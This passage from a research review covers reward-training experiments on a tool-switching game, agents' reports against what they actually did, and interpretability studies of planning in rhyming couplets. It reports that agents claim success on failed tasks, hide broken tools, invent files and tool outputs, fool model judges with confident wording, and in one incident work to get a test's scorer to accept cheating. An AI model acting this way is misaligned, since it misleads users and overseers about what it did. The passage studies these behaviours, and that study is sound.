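where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. When 5% of locks have changed, the belief rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

If only one attempt remains, the hammer will succeed with probability b(k) and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − b(k)). The hammer is the better choice once b(k) exceeds 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. A player trying to get out of the room should therefore use the key again after one failure and the hammer after two.

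The scripted player that produced the training games tries the key first and then switches to the hammer with probability b(k), so after two failures it picks up the hammer 57% of the time. This is deliberately inefficient, since by then always taking the hammer would be better. The two explanations therefore predict different behaviour. A model that imitates the player will switch in proportion to its belief, while a model that maximises success will go from never switching to always switching when the belief passes 0.44.

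### From hedging to deciding

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured a *switch probability*, the model's probability of using the hammer divided by its combined probability of using either tool. They calculated it exactly from the model's output probabilities at fixed points in the game, after zero to three failures.

Before any reward training, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. They distinguished rules that rarely change from rules that often do, even though the failure looks the same in both. The models had therefore learned the rules and how much each failure should count, so poor rule learning can't explain why they still took the worse option in a large share of cases, as a plain predictor would.

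The researchers then trained the models with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. The table shows the resulting switch probabilities, and also the probabilities that two of the theoretical choice rules give assuming one attempt remains.

| Situation | Rational belief | Before reward training | After reward training | Success-conditioned predictor | Goal pursuer |
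|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 100% |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | 85% | 100% |

The agent has seen one failure in both the first and third rows, but the better action is the key in the first and the hammer in the third. Reward training lowered the probability of switching in the first row and raised it in the third. A general habit of switching sooner would have raised both probabilities, and a stronger preference for the familiar tool would have lowered both. After training, the models' choices depended more on which action was likely to work.

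The trained models did not become goal pursuers, however. They still switched 10% of the time when they should never have switched, and kept using the key 23% of the time when they should always have switched. Their choices were closer to those of a success-conditioned predictor, which multiplies how often the scripted player took each action by that action's chance of success. After two failures with the reliable lock, for instance, this gives 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32 for the hammer and 0.43 × 0.35 = 0.15 for the key, so the predictor switches 68% of the time. The resemblance may be a coincidence of how long training lasted, because the reward had no penalty for drifting from the original model and further training might have sharpened the choices. Judging by these curves, though, the old habit still influenced the models' choices.

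A sharp change would be harder to interpret in a commercial model, because some of the people in its training data presumably give up on a key at the right moment, and the model could be imitating them.

### When reward training finds the effective action

Reward can strengthen an action only if the model sometimes tries it. To study this, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made timely switching rarer in the training games. A second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, played most of these games. The share of decisions in which a player switched after two failures ranged from one in 23 to one in 23,000.

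Reward training on the usual budget did not teach the switch in any of the 90 runs with models that had seen it in at most one of every 232 decisions. Because these models kept earning rewards with the key, which usually works but fails in a changed world, their already small probability of using the hammer fell by a further quarter to a half.

When switching was more common, 53 of 210 runs learned to switch for all nine rules in the test, 138 learned it for none, and only 19 fell in between. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reward training, yet its switch probability for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had apparently learned something general, such as "if the default tool fails, try the other one".

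The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from a single number, which they tested on 400 runs. Their training method has the model attempt each problem several times, as a group, and makes the attempts that did better than the group's average more likely. If every attempt in the group fails, or every attempt succeeds, the group teaches nothing. The number that matters is how many groups will contain at least one attempt that switches and wins, and the researchers could estimate it before training from the original model's probabilities. Written out, it is

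expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)^N]

where *q* is the chance that a single attempt at that problem switches in time and wins, and *N* is the number of attempts in the group. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. With 10 the chance was one in ten, and with 80 it was nine in ten.

This explains why the same amount of practice could have very different results. A budget of 102,400 attempts covers 25,600 problems in groups of 4, but only 400 problems in groups of 256. With 5% of locks changed, using the hammer earns a reward in only about 20 of those 400 problems, which is too few. One of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch. More practice also helped in a case that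 had looked hopeless, where the switch had appeared in one decision out of 232. With four to eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. Across twelve variations in method and model size, some runs needed two or three times as many successful groups, but counting these groups always predicted success better than counting attempts or problems.

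The formula for the best reward-trained policy implies that a large enough reward will outweigh any habit, but these results suggest that real training may stop far short of that policy if the model almost never samples the effective action. An agent that keeps pressing the wrong button after reward training may have pressed the right one too rarely during training to learn from the reward. Chance decides many borderline runs, so a test of a single trained model is weak evidence about what its training method usually produces.

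Success is also ambiguous, because "if the default tool fails, try the other one" is a good rule in this game, and a model could follow it from habit without considering what the other tool does. This habit would produce the same transfer across rules as comparing outcomes. One way to check would be to add a third tool and state that the alternative is broken, since only a model following the habit would still choose the alternative.

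Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues began extending the work to larger models by testing OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The prompt described the game in ordinary language and stated that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time when the default tool was weakly associated with the obstacle and 74% when it was strongly associated. Versions from later in post-training switched more readily. Part of the difference between rules was present before any failure, because the model was already less likely to choose the alternative when the association was strong. The researchers could not repeat the reward training because OLMo won only 60% of games in the normal world and lost almost all the others by writing an invalid move.

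## Tasks in which a convincing report differs from a finished task

A player in the tool game either leaves the room or doesn't, and nothing the player writes can change the result. Most working agents also write a report, and users often read nothing else. An agent can tell a customer in one sentence that a refund is on its way, but issuing the refund may take several correct changes to a database. An agent can therefore write the report that usually ends a task without completing the steps that should come before it. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing agents' reports with a record of what the agents changed.

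### Four ways for a run to end

An agent may or may not have reached the goal state, and it may or may not claim that it has. This gives four possible endings:

| | Agent claims completion | Agent does not claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal state reached | Verified success | Unreported success |
| Goal state not reached | False success | Unclaimed failure |

Unclaimed failures include runs in which the agent admits failure and runs in which it uses up its steps without reporting anything. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define false success similarly, by comparing a judgement of the run with a judgement of the report. They do not treat a mismatch as proof of intent to deceive, and they train probes to detect false success from a model's internal states.

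The three targets predict each ending under different conditions:

| Ending | Text-directed | Approval-directed | World-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The usual steps happen to work | The reader checks the result, or doing the work is the easiest way to satisfy the reader | The agent is able to reach the goal |
| Unreported success | The transcript does not yet look finished | Rare, because readers like to hear of success | The agent cannot tell that it has succeeded, or the report has no bearing on the goal |
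| False success | The transcript looks like a finished job | The reader cannot check | The agent is mistaken, or the report has no bearing on the goal |
| Unclaimed failure | The transcript contains an obvious failure | The reader would notice a false claim, or rewards honesty | The agent cannot reach the goal, and an honest report might bring help |

Neither an honest report nor a false report of success settles whether an agent has a world-directed target. Suppose the waterworks agent cannot stop the pump because both buttons are dead. If an honest report would lead the supervisor to send an electrician, an agent that aims to stop the pump has a reason to write one. If nobody acts on the reports, that aim gives it no reason to prefer a true report to a false one.

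Every target can produce almost every ending. As on the waterworks panel, the useful evidence therefore comes from seeing which runs end differently when an experimenter changes what the transcript shows or what the reader can check.

### Customer-service agents and their databases

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes the largest comparison of reports with outcomes. It uses 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A run succeeds only if it leaves the environment, such as the company's database, in the state the task calls for. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 runs failed.

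Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" counted as claims of completion, and those with "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The sorting matched a manual check for 91.5% of 200 messages.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
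|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of the failed runs. About one in ten of all airline and retail runs ended in false success. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, because a run fails if any required part of the final state is wrong. For example, if an agent refunded the wrong amount and then reported that the refund had gone through, the run would count as a false success, even though the agent had attempted the task and may not have detected the error.

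The share of failed tasks that the model reported as successful ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Advani read that model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. Such reasoning makes a claim of success a more plausible continuation but adds no information about the database.

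A second set of runs, from AppWorld, can be checked without searching for phrases because the agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents handle tasks such as payments, shopping and email by sending commands to simulated apps. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four agent designs. Two of the designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The software around the model may have caused this. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without recording a status. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

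In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent read a lot and changed little or nothing. For example, it might look up payment records several times and then declare the task complete without changing anything. False success made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had sent an average of 23 commands, while those that admitted failure had sent 37. This is consistent with agents choosing plausible next steps over steps that achieve the goal, since a series of lookups followed by "success" resembles the record of a finished job. But an agent that misread the request as only asking for information would leave the same record.

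### Why model judges believed the reports

Developers often use a language model as a judge to decide whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 295 of the customer-service runs. Advani measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result for any judge under any prompt was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not raise it.

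Confident language appears to be a large part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs whose agents admitted failure, whether or not the confident agents had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only slightly, from 0.58 to its best of 0.64, when Advani removed the closing message. In AppWorld, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges seemed to take a long series of commands as a sign of success, and the best judge scored only 0.54.

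The runs did contain evidence of failure. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen in training. If staff could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from labelled examples and the judges had not. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell below 0.7.

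These errors would matter most if a judge of this kind supplied the rewards in post-training. A confident closing message would then be both the usual ending and the one that earns approval, so text-directed and approval-directed targets would predict the same false claims. Rewards could then strengthen a habit the model had already learned in pre-training, though Advani did not study training and developers may use better judges.

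### The low rate in telecom

Telecom is the only one of the three domains in which the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the agent claims to have restored a phone's data connection, for example, the customer may be able to check the phone and reply that it still doesn't work. False successes make up 3% of telecom failures, a low rate that could mean checking prevents false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

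The domains also differ in other ways. Telecom agents troubleshoot devices, while agents in the other domains change bookings and orders. The telecom agents succeeded in 89% of runs, compared with 78% in each of the other domains, so their failures may come from more unusual problems. The counting method could also contribute to the difference, since the phrases that mark a false success include statements about refunds, which are more common in shops than in phone repairs. To isolate the effect of checking, an experimenter would have to run the same tasks twice and change only whether the customer can see the result.

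Even if checking reduced false claims in that experiment, we would not know what the agents are aiming at. An approval-directed agent would make fewer false claims because the customer would reject them. A text-directed agent would do the same once the customer's complaint was in the transcript, because conversations seldom end happily right after someone says "it still doesn't work". A world-directed agent would learn from the complaint that it had more to do. To distinguish approval-directed agents from text-directed ones, an experimenter could tell the agent that the customer will check its work, but keep the result of the check out of the transcript until the agent has finished. The warning could make careful work a more plausible continuation, so this test would need a control prompt that asks for the same care without mentioning a check.

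### Household tasks without feedback

Customer-service runs give an agent plenty of text about what its actions did. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) presents VIGIL, a test that removes this feedback. VIGIL has 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, with tasks such as finding a lamp and switching it on. The agent sees one first-person image per step and gets no message about whether an action worked. It has to end each episode with a report such as "success" or "fail", or such as "open" or "closed" when the task is only to inspect something.

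VIGIL measures both the share of episodes in which the home ends in the goal state and the share in which the agent also reports this correctly. The table gives both scores for five of the models, with the most common reporting failure for which Chen and colleagues give a figure.

| Model | Goal state reached | Reached and correctly reported | Notable reporting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report in 24.6% of episodes |
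| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report in 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report in 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report in 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report in 69.9% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao had more than twice as many verified successes. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but never wrote a report in 201 of them, which accounts for most of its lost successes. In those episodes, it usually kept moving around the home until it ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues found that correct reports came, on average, within about two steps of reaching the goal, so InternVL was probably not about to report when it ran out of steps.

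An approval-directed agent that had detected it was finished would have reported finishing. InternVL's behaviour is easier to explain if it could not identify the finished state in the images. The behaviour also fits a text-directed target, because another movement command is a plausible next step after a long series of them.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's two scores differ by only 4.1 points, mainly because it rarely reached the goal. It made a false report in more than two-thirds of episodes. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no measurable progress on the task.

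Chen and colleagues give two explanations for such claims. The model may misjudge the state of the home, or it may report success as a default way to end the episode, regardless of the evidence. Their test cannot distinguish between the two. The second is close to a text-directed target, because records of tasks usually end with "success" and the agent could have ended the episode just as easily by writing "fail".

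A further experiment makes it less likely that misjudging the images fully explains the false reports, at least for one model. Chen and colleagues told the agents after each action whether an object was out of reach or something had blocked their path. Neither signal revealed whether the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which it reached the goal rose by only 2.7 points, and the share in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points. The signals may have helped it recognise that it had not finished. They may also have made "success" a less plausible next line by adding visible failures to the transcript. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5.4, whose false reports fell by only 3.6 points.

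Text feedback doesn't guarantee accurate reports either. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot and gave them a written result after every action. In one task, the robot had to swap a mug and a cube. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success at the end of all 306 attempts, although only 75.5% had succeeded, so its reports gave no information about which attempts had worked. Shaji and colleagues used a heavily compressed version of the model, which may have impaired it. Some attempts failed because the robot had just finished another task and the model insisted that it had already done the swap, then refused to start.

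### Missing files and broken tools

In the experiments so far, an agent that made a false claim might not have detected that it had failed. Tests with missing files and broken tools reduce this uncertainty because the agent usually receives an error message or can see that the information is absent.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked. The researchers borrowed the term "upward deception" from studies of organisations, where it describes employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They applied it to any run in which the final report makes the task look more successful than it was, whether or not the model has learned to deceive. GPT-5, one of the 11 models, judged all the reports, including its own.

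| Obstacle | Behaviour counted as deceptive | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers without mentioning the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
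| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The requested file does not exist online | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Judging from the logs, many of these reports were probably not due to simple ignorance. In one case, an agent looked for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Its transcript contained the fact it needed for an honest report, as in the earlier cases where a model named the right option but chose another.

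Some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. This happened in 22% of tasks with no download tool and 45% of tasks with a nonexistent file. These figures exclude cases in which the agent gave any hint that the file was artificial.

Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had concealed failures most often, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A fixed format may leave no place to mention a broken tool, so some of what the test counts as deception is obedience to the user's other instructions. Obedience doesn't explain all of it, because concealment remained common without the format.

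Explicitly instructing the models not to guess and to report any problem also reduced concealment, from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83% to 50% for Kimi and from 78% to 30% for GLM. This drop is consistent with both a text-directed and an approval-directed target, because the instruction makes an honest report a more plausible response and also indicates what the user will accept.

In the original tasks, the agent had to download a document and then analyse it. When Guo and colleagues removed the analysis and asked only for the download, the models reported failure somewhat more often, but they invented files at least as often as before. The agents were therefore not inventing files only to have something to analyse. An approval-directed target predicts this behaviour, because a file with the right name would satisfy a user who glanced at the folder. A text-directed target also remains possible,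 because the transcript of a successful download would contain such a file too.

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Training may reward answers that look helpful and complete more than it rewards accuracy about what happened, and agents may treat an error message as a minor setback because they have no guidance on how to respond to it.

### A label that reports success

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied error messages more closely. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values in fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The tool never returned a usable value, and retrying produced the same result. Some responses were labelled "status: error". Others were labelled "status: ok", but the value was missing, garbled, out of date or replaced with "[REDACTED]".

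With a typical company prompt, the model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of cases. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool had not supplied in usable form or gave a false reason for refusing. No answers were dishonest when the label reported an error. When the label reported success, the rate ranged from 3.5% if the tool's response was cut off early to 45.3% if it was redacted.

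The label has a similar role to the words on the crossed panel. In every case the agent lacked the value, but "status: ok" usually comes before an answer and "status: error" before an apology. The results fit a model that follows the label, but also one that tries to report accurately and overlooks unflagged failures. The highest figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the tool's output. An answer that gives the balance as "[REDACTED]" is unhelpful, but it probably wouldn't convince a reader that the agent had found the balance.

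Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Instructions that only told the model to check the tool's output reduced the rate to 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lacked an accepted way to say that the lookup had failed. But the instruction requiring a status line also listed redacted and unreadable values as failures, so it may have helped the model recognise these as failures.

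Because every lookup in the benchmark failed, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A matched control with working tools would show whether the instruction makes reports more accurate or only makes the model report failure more often. The hidden-constraint problems had the same weakness until researchers added versions without the constraint.

The model gave no dishonest answers after a clear error, which also seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose agents often concealed failures after receiving error messages. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The account balances were fictional and available only from the tool, whereas Guo and colleagues' agents could search the web, use a similar file or guess from general knowledge, and many of their tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format. A clear error message may be enough to prevent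 dishonest answers when the only alternative is to invent a number, but not when the agent can produce something that looks like the requested work.

### What developers have reported about their own models

Developers have run similar tests and published some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3. OpenAI classifies a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

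| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI explains that reward training can teach a model to trick fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The training situations included broken tools and missing inputs, so they closely resembled the tests. Admitting failure may therefore have become GPT-5's usual action in such situations, just as pressing ON becomes the usual action for an agent that has practised on crossed panels.

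Tests by other groups suggest that the improvement carried over unevenly. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 never concealed a failure when the requested file did not exist. But it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of tasks when there was no download tool, and it answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% when the file-reading tool was broken. A model that had learned to report accurately regardless of the obstacle should not vary this much between similar tasks. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a case in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature and invented both a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it.

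Later results from Anthropic show a similar improvement between models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that require tools the model does not have. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided inventing anything in 35.1% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Its rate rose to 93.8% when the prompt referred to a missing attachment.

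The earlier Claude models often made up both a command to the missing tool and its result, as if a real program had run. A text-directed target could lead a model to do this, because in its training transcripts a command is followed by its output. Invented output is useless to an agent whose goal is to get the information, though it might satisfy a reader who did not know that the tool was missing. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. This is more useful to the user, but it could also be a trained response to this kind of prompt.

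### When agents work on the grader

A false report takes little effort, so it is often unclear whether the agent was seeking the reader's approval or just completing a familiar pattern. Sustained work to influence a grader is better evidence that it was seeking approval. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their conclusion that the agents made a prolonged effort to get the test's scorer to accept cheating.

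If an agent finds out what the scorer accepts and changes its actions to match, that is evidence against the idea that it aims only to produce convincing text. The usual action in a test is to attempt the problem and submit an answer, and text can make that attempt look complete whatever the scorer does with it. An agent that adapts to the scorer is choosing its actions for a result outside the text.

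The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model could be predicting what a character would do in a story about hackers or about AI systems that cheat in tests. It might also have learned from earlier reward training that looking for weaknesses in a scorer tends to earn reward, and now do so out of habit. A stronger test would change what the scorer accepts without changing the story around it, and measure whether the agent's actions change to match.

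Passing this test would not show that an agent was pursuing the assigned task. Suppose the waterworks replaces the supervisor with software that closes the ticket once the meter reads zero. An agent works out how the meter sends its readings and makes it report zero while the water keeps flowing. It has learned how part of its environment works and found an unusual action that reliably closes the ticket. A world-directed agent would need the same abilities to stop the pump on a crossed panel.

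When the scorer is accurate, aiming to finish the task and aiming for a passing grade lead to the same behaviour, as they did when the supervisor read the meter herself. A high score on a well-designed divergence task can therefore be good evidence that an agent selects actions for their results, without showing which of these results it wants. Its behaviour can distinguish the two aims only if it knows of a way to pass without finishing and could also finish the task. If it can't finish the task, cheating may show only what it does after honest work has failed.

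## Experiments on planning toward later words

The evidence so far comes from what models write and do. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that later words are already affecting what it writes. Many of these experiments use rhyming couplets, because the first line determines what sound the second must end with before the model starts writing it.

### Reading and altering activations

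At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the computation at later tokens can use. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain enough information to make that prediction.

In an *intervention*, the researcher changes a model's activations while the model is running and looks for changes in the output. Activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, and this list is often the average difference between the activations for two groups of prompts. Other interventions use a transcoder, a separate network that re-expresses part of the model's computation as many *features*. Only a few features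 are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researcher can suppress or amplify these features.

A probe alone cannot show that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At the 4, a probe could predict the 10 because it always comes three steps later. But the model can continue the sequence one number at a time without preparing for the 10. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer from other information in the activations.

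Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well, scoring about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 when choosing among four animals. They replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually its choice did not change. The words before the animal also did little to narrow the choice, since adjectives such as "small" and "curious" fit almost any animal.

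### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, writes couplets. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. This indicates that the model did not just choose each word to fit the ones before and look for a rhyme only at the end.

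When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features that lead to comparisons, which produced the word "like".

Injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem about moonlight, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The model changed the words before "rabbit" so that the line made sense, although it no longer rhymed.

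This is good evidence that the model can plan a line around its last word, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The model may have improvised the other poems, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

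### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned this result into a definition. A model is planning if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output a particular word or concept later, with at least one other token in between.
2. *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write preceding words that make the later one fit.

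A representation that meets both conditions is *future-word lookahead*, an internal representation of a later word that causally shapes the words before it. The second condition excludes cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably didn't help produce "is".

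Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences in which a later word determines the form of an earlier one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". In another task, the number of dogs falls from five to one, and the model has to write "is" rather than "are" before it writes the number.

| Model size (parameters) | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
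|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | More often | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always |

The small models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They failed to make the verb agree with the number that followed.

Suppressing the features for the planned word made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously done so correctly, and amplifying those features fivefold made "an" more likely where they had wrongly failed to write it. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a". This makes sense because "a" is more common, so a model can write it without using the planned word, but needs the planned word to choose "an" instead.

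The dog sentences make it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, since "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed unit. The ability is inconsistent, however. On a Spanish version of the task, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect.

### Do models plan whole lines?

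Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and Hanna and Ameisen found only forward planning in them. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. The models seemed to begin the second line with little preparation and retrieve the first line's rhyme sound as they neared the end. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

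In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the first line. If the earlier words had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should still reach it more often than chance, and all 23 models did. They also steered models towards a new rhyme, which changed one line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

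Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view, so a model could find the rhyme whatever the intervening words were, which would hide a modest benefit from better preparation. Maar and colleagues removed the first line from view. However, a line's subject could also make a rhyme more likely. Words about darkness make "night" more likely even if the model never planned to write it, and steering with averages from lines that end in "-ight" might change the subject as well as the sound.

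### Where the plan is

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish two properties that a position in the text, such as the line break, can have. The position has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better there than elsewhere, and it is a *causally active planning site* if replacing the activations there changes the rhyme.

The researchers tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the first token of the second line. The researchers then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one prompt to the other. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's last word when they replaced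 the activations in every layer.

| Model | Change at the last word of the first line | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, the probe could read the rhyme there, but changing the activations had almost no effect. The line break may pick up information from the word before it that the model never uses at that position. Size does not explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B.

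In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. The researchers traced this move to five attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective single layer. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

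The high figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they look, because replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is much like editing the prompt, and any model that rhymes has to use the word it is rhyming with. The same is true of Maar and colleagues' steering, which worked on the last word in every model but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so their results are evidence about forward planning but not about whether the preceding words were chosen to fit the rhyme.

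### Planned words in computer code

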